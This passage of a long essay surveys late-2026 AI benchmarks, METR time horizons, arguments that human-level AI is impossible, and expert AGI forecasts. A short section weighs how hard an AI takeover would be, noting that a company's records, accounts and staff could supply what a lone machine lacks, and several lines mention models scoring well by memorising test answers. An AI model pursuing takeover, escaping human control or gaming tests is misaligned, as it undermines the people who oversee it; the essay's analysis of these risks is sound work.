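GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems has improved most visibly on the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure this ability. In the first two versions, each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and applies it to a new grid. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024.

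ARC-AGI-2 is a 2025 set of puzzles that combine several rules. More than 400 people tried them, and the average person solved 60%, while panels of experts solved them all. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, so a program that can run offline now does much better than the average person.

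ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Finishing a level is not enough for a high score, because the test measures how quickly a player learns. If people need h actions to complete a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

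(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, a machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more, according to the formula in *Schema* (2026), with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. In a game of five levels, a machine that matched people on the first four and failed the last would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. If it had needed twice as many actions as they did, it would score 17%.

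When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation ran the model in two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed conversations that grew too long.

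The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing its conversations. But Astra's higher score is the better guide to what it can do in practice, since users can run it with its memory switched on.

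With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra wrote out each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. This looks much like the world model that LeCun thinks language models lack, though each game is a very small world. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a human participant attempted.

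ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player that explores patiently will eventually learn everything it needs to know, which is true of few jobs.

### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Astra solved 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

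Almost no well-educated adult could solve any of these FrontierMath problems, so the result far exceeds what Hendrycks and colleagues' standard requires in mathematics. But solving such problems is only part of a mathematician's job. Someone else chose them, knew that each had an answer, and didn't ask for a full proof. FrontierMath doesn't test the ability to decide which questions are worth a year of work.

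### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In its simplest form the curve is

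P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people and not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster.

The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, at about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time then fell to nearer four months. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that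 it fails, but METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the results can't distinguish a horizon of twenty hours from one of two hundred.

METR has since added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title also includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

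A tenfold increase in task length also does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, was much harder. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but not the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

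### Reliability

A worker who fails half the time is of little use unless someone can spot the failures cheaply, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. These are much shorter. In February 2026, before a correction to METR's calculations, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives

t = h / 4^(1/b),

and a fourteenfold gap between the two horizons implies that b is about 0.53, a very gentle slope. If the same curve held all the way to 99% reliability, the horizon would be about nine seconds. That figure is an extrapolation and nobody should rely on it. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But on a slope this gentle, a model that can often do a day's work will still sometimes fail at a job of a few minutes.

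The failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed. An employer who knew which tasks were which could use the model quite safely, but a task's length alone doesn't show which group it belongs to.

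### Judgement, memory and physical skill

Models do worse when nobody can define success in advance. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

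Training may partly explain why models fall short on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' shortfall, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

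GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories suggests that learning on the job is another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds, such as long context windows and searchable documents, "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Astra's results suggest that workarounds can help a lot within a single game, but a job lasts longer, and an employee of five years knows many things that nobody wrote down.

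METR's figures don't include the advantage of already knowing a project. The professionals who set its human times were new to the tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that someone who knew the project would be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon can do work that takes a newcomer a day but might take an experienced colleague a morning.

Robots remain far behind humans in physical skill. By mid-2026 none had met Brooks's standard of getting around almost any American home, which most ten-year-olds could do on a first visit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Progress was roughly exponential there too, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model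 had a 16-hour horizon in software, its horizon in a domain three orders of magnitude lower would be about one minute.

### Why scores can exceed ability

A model can do well on a test because it has seen the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar or identical to the test. They advise testers to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. To guard against this problem, ARC Prize publishes only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3.

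A wrong answer key normally lowers a good model's score, because correct answers get no credit. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may have seen that answer before, since that is the easiest way to arrive at the same mistake. Automatic checks can also pass work that does not do what the task required, so METR's staff look for cheating and review suspect runs by hand before they publish a result.

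Even with cleaner questions, published trends would still come mostly from the kinds of work where AI is improving fastest. A benchmark needs tasks that can be scored, preferably by computer, and those tasks are also the best material for reinforcement learning. Developers therefore train AI on the same kinds of work that testers measure. METR found that performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For example, a program can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to maintain.

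In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He finds that real tasks are messier and the horizons far shorter, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These records are also a selected sample, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may save the hardest for the newest model. Still, they bear more directly than any benchmark on whether AI can do a person's job, and they are a good reason not to read METR's trend as a forecast for work in general.

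### What remains of the no-rival claim

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful and thought that people might look back in a few years and date AGI's creation to about this time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Entrepreneur reports that the management professor Ethan Mollick prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

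Calo's picture of AI as a collection of purpose-built machines is out of date. One model can now answer research-level mathematics questions, learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, and complete software tasks that take a professional many hours, though nobody designed it for any one of these. The "not soon" version of the no-rival claim is also much harder to defend than it was in 2017, at least for computer work that people can check. But Calo would still be right that no machine rivals people in every domain. Physical skill, lasting memory and judgement are large exceptions, and the lack of physical skill alone is enough for machines to fail the test he set.

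AI could be dangerous even with those exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before AGI. One could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another could run complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks, and a third could carry out all of AI research without human help, the starting point of Bostrom's intelligence explosion. A system could do any of these without being able to perceive music well or cross a cluttered room. AI is already strong in the skills relevant to cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

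Uneven ability makes a takeover harder. A plan with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, has only an 11% chance of succeeding, and a machine that fails partway may reveal what it was doing. It would also have to remember its plan for months, and it would need people to maintain the power stations and repair the computers it runs on. These obstacles matter most for a machine working alone. A company that uses such a system supplies much of what it lacks, including permanent records, access to accounts, and staff who will do physical work when asked by email.

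## Is machine general intelligence impossible or ill-defined?

Unlike Calo, other writers give reasons to think that machines will never match people. Some try to prove mathematically that human-level AI is impossible or out of practical reach, while others say that "general intelligence" describes nothing real, even in people.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith mean "never" literally. As Landgrebe and Smith put it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), an AI that could equal human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

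1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because a few equations capture what it does. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models among them. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares language models to a weather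 forecast, which emulates the weather only in part.

The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X], as T grows without limit.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that fails this condition from Ole Peters, who works on the mathematics of economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting wealth because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

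Machine learning also requires the future to resemble the past. Engineers adjust a network until its average error on past examples is low, but that average predicts later performance only if later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that break this condition, so no sample of the past is ever adequate.

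Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to handle. If the player stakes only a quarter of their wealth in each round, a toss multiplies the total by 1.125 or 0.9, and the typical player gains about 0.6% a round. A short program can work out that stake. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems. But since non-ergodicity alone does not make a process too hard for a machine, their argument depends on the second premise, which is a claim about what mathematicians and engineers will never manage to do. William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes this objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and have not ruled out other kinds of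 theory.

People also have to learn from a limited past and act in a world that keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people succeed, and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to such processes without preparation. They are materialists, so they do not attribute this ability to a soul. So at least one physical system, the brain, can do what they say no machine will, and evolution produced it without using any mathematical model.

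### Building a rival without copying a brain

If no computer can reproduce human intelligence, that blocks Bostrom's argument only if a machine must reproduce human intelligence to rival it. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without containing a model of a grandmaster's brain. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that systems that improve through self-play or by exploring a simulation can surpass people without imitating them. A partial model of human intelligence may be enough to surpass people, just as a partial model of the weather is enough to warn a town about a storm.

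Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the world, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. They say that a trained network is still a model, even if nobody wrote it down, and that it can capture only the regularities in its data. This is a serious point, but it makes the dispute one of degree. People have to build and test machines to find out how far a machine can get in an open world with partial models.

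Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes argue from physics. The brain is a physical system, and the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their starting state, which nobody could measure. They are right that this is hopeless as an engineering plan. They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But the original brain isn't such a model either, and an exact simulation would cope with surprises as well as the original did.

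The same defenders cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Training might never find it, and intelligent behaviour in a changing world might not be a fixed function.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality", though machines might manage it in highly restricted contexts. Language models now converse about almost anything, so they were wrong to limit machines to such contexts. Their claim about full generality has not been refuted, partly because it is hard to say what would refute it.

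In 2026 they predicted that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines cannot handle anything absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the mostly unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 count against this prediction, although a game with fixed rules is more predictable than a conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith do have good grounds for distrusting many benchmark scores. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including some tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models could reproduce some of the official answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such failures weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

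### A proof that learning is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), they grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with a human-like mind could exist, but they claim to prove that nobody could find one by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

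They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, A, that fits in her computer's memory and does slightly better than chance at choosing human-like behaviour:

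Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed on every attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

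A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. If n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues show that AI-by-Learning, as they formalise it, is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no tractable method exists for NP-hard problems.

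The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

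1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there almost certainly is none, since the method would probably have found something better than chance.
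5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that learning each part of the mind separately would not help, because combining the parts would also be intractable.

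### Which data the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy places the error in the second step, where the method receives examples that have nothing to do with human behaviour. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for the distribution of human behaviour in their informal account and for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in their proof. A method might learn the distribution of human behaviour but fail on many of the other distributions. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

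Guerzhoy shows a flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so it would apply equally well to recognising the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, which computer scientists had roughly known since the 1980s.

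Their result is about the worst case, which can be much harder than the cases people meet in practice. Guerzhoy compares it with the problem of setting true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions. No known method does this quickly for every list, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition involves only two switches. Showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list, because the difficulty of the general problem does not prove it.

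Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and thirsty people look for a drink. A learning method can exploit these regularities if it starts with suitable assumptions, known as inductive biases. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. These assumptions would be useless for data scrambled by a good encryption program, and the worst case is so bad because it includes such data.

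Children learn human behaviour in a few years, which is evidence that it can be learned from a suitable starting point. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took an immense time to find that starting point, and that engineers may never find an equivalent. They may be right, but their argument would then rest on a conjecture about how long a search will take rather than on a theorem.

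Language models make the theorem hard to apply to existing data. Writing is a human behaviour, and a language model predicts the next word of ordinary text far more often than random guessing would. The theorem is about how the resources needed grow as situations become longer, so success at one length does not contradict it, but it also does not establish whether the task is feasible at the lengths that matter in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the resources needed to be astronomical for situations of real human complexity, but they would need to know more about human behaviour to prove it.

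Guerzhoy considers two ways someone might repair the proof. One is to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, which nobody knows how to do. The other is to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages by hand, for instance, but neither a machine nor another person could predict the result without the secret key, so this example would not distinguish machines from people. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable, and accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases.

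Even a sound version of the theorem would not affect most of Bostrom's argument, because the theorem is about machines that behave like people. Van Rooij and colleagues focus on human-like behavior because they want psychologists to stop treating AI systems as models of the mind. But a machine that designs weapons or plans a cyberattack in a way no person would is just as dangerous, and harder to predict.

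### Whether anything has general intelligence

In 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. The same year, François Chollet wrote that every intelligence is specialised for the problems it faces. Steven Pinker similarly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single power that could solve any problem if a machine had enough of it.

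LeCun takes the same view of people. In a talk at Columbia University, he said that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because "humans are highly specialized", according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. He argued that we don't notice our limits because there are problems we can't imagine. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he went further on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He gave the example of chess, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible continuations.

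Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the human brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general. In theory, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

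LeCun developed his side in the 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They doubt that brains are general even in Hassabis's sense, and say that such generality would matter little anyway, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention. A panel of 300 switches, for example, has 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose a rule determines whether a lamp lights up for each setting. Almost all possible rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store the whole list of results, which neither a brain nor a computer could do.

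Neither standard is much use for comparing people with machines. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, since an ordinary laptop could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory. The standard that LeCun and his co-authors reject is too demanding, because hardly anyone needs to learn a rule with no pattern. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Like the intractability proof, the theorem covers huge numbers of patternless problems that rarely occur in practice. Calo's claim should be judged by a narrower kind of generality, the ability to learn a wide range of the tasks that people care about. People clearly have that ability, whether or not we call it general intelligence.

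### Superiority without generality

If people are specialised too, a machine does not have to be general to surpass them in the abilities that give them power over other animals. Kelly is right that no single scale ranks people above squirrels in everything, but this has not protected squirrels from people. Bats can find insects by echo in the dark, and squirrels remember their acorns. People still decide whether to cut down the wood where both live, because they are better at planning, making tools and working together.

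Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that people are very useful without being general, so AI can be powerful without being general. In place of artificial general intelligence, they propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A system that reached this goal and then used its ability widely would meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which does not require universal competence.

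Their preference for specialists could still be somewhat reassuring. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to do each worse than a specialist would, because it has to divide its resources. Folding proteins doesn't require the ability to plan an escape from human control. If specialists were best in every field, perhaps no single machine would have all the skills that a takeover requires. But Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Programming, planning and AI research have a good deal in common, and one model can already do some of each, so specialisation need not keep the most dangerous skills in separate systems.

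Although LeCun objects to the term "general intelligence", a commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". On the podcast where he dismissed general intelligence, his reason for not fearing such machines was that intelligence does not make something want to dominate.

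## When experts expect it, and whether AI could speed its own progress

Calo's conclusion about the foreseeable future requires only the mildest version of the no-rival claim, that machines will not match people soon. He said mainstream researchers believed machines able to intend harm were hundreds of years away, but he cited no survey to support this. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI and one of the people Calo thanks in his essay, had published a poll of leading researchers the year before, which Calo could have cited.

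### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. Its only question was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. Of these, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

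Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disputed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was worried. Bostrom himself thought the typical dates in expert surveys were too early. Dafoe and Russell argued that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does. They also pointed out that the poll had not asked about danger, and that its results could equally have produced the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

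*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, asked several groups about danger, including the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who replied from that group gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni had some reason to want a different sample, because delegates at a conference on general AI were twice as likely to reply as the people Müller and Bostrom approached overall, and typically gave earlier dates. But the two polls agree quite well on timing, since most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become as likely as not.

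The poll gives little support to "hundreds of years", because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2400 would have given the same answer. It also gives limited support to "never", which three quarters of the fellows rejected. Etzioni's own position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. The urgency also depends on how long safeguards would take to develop. If they would take 30 years and superintelligence is 30 years away, work on them has to start now.

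### What later surveys found

AI Impacts has also run its own, larger surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimate when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026, it was 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the latest.

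Other respondents, asked when every occupation could be fully automated, gave a much later date, 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 56 years apart, and the survey's researchers aren't sure why. Perhaps people who think about a whole job remember difficulties that they overlook when they think about tasks. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer far more than eight years of progress did. In 2022 the date for occupations was 2164, so Calo's "hundreds of years" was not absurd by that measure.

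When a risk is catastrophic, earlier dates matter as well as the 50% date. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Most people would not call a danger remote if it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming possible within four years.

The survey has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

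An AAAI panel asked a different question in 2025. Of the 475 researchers who took part in its survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. That is strong support for the view that present methods will not be enough, but researchers who hold this view may still expect someone to find what is missing soon. In a small poll from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought this required a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that such AI already existed or would exist within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views. Only 3.9% said it could never exist.

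### What the dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. For the panel, general AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it arriving before 2100, so the experts' chance of general AI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

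Some of the panel's other answers are easy to misread. For questions that no measurement can settle, the Institute asks its experts what share of the panel will later choose a given description of the world. A critic pointed out that its first report presented these answers as plain probabilities. The corrected wording, which *Introducing LEAP* quotes, is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI has followed the "rapid" scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone certain that a quarter of the panel would call progress rapid whatever happened could give nearly the same answer.

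In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, one system must pass a version of the Turing test, score well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The criteria for general AI add a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car.

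The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses milestones for automating the work of AI companies. Its "automated coder" exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

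| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
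| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | 2027 |

Despite their different dates, these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Someone could consistently accept both the first and last rows of the table, because AI could do all of an AI company's research in 2027 and still be worse than a good nurse or plumber for many years. The last row matters most for Bostrom's intelligence explosion, which requires only a machine that is good at AI research.

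### How forecasts have fared

Confident predictions of early dates have often been wrong. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of the abilities of a well-educated adult. It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's forecast of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

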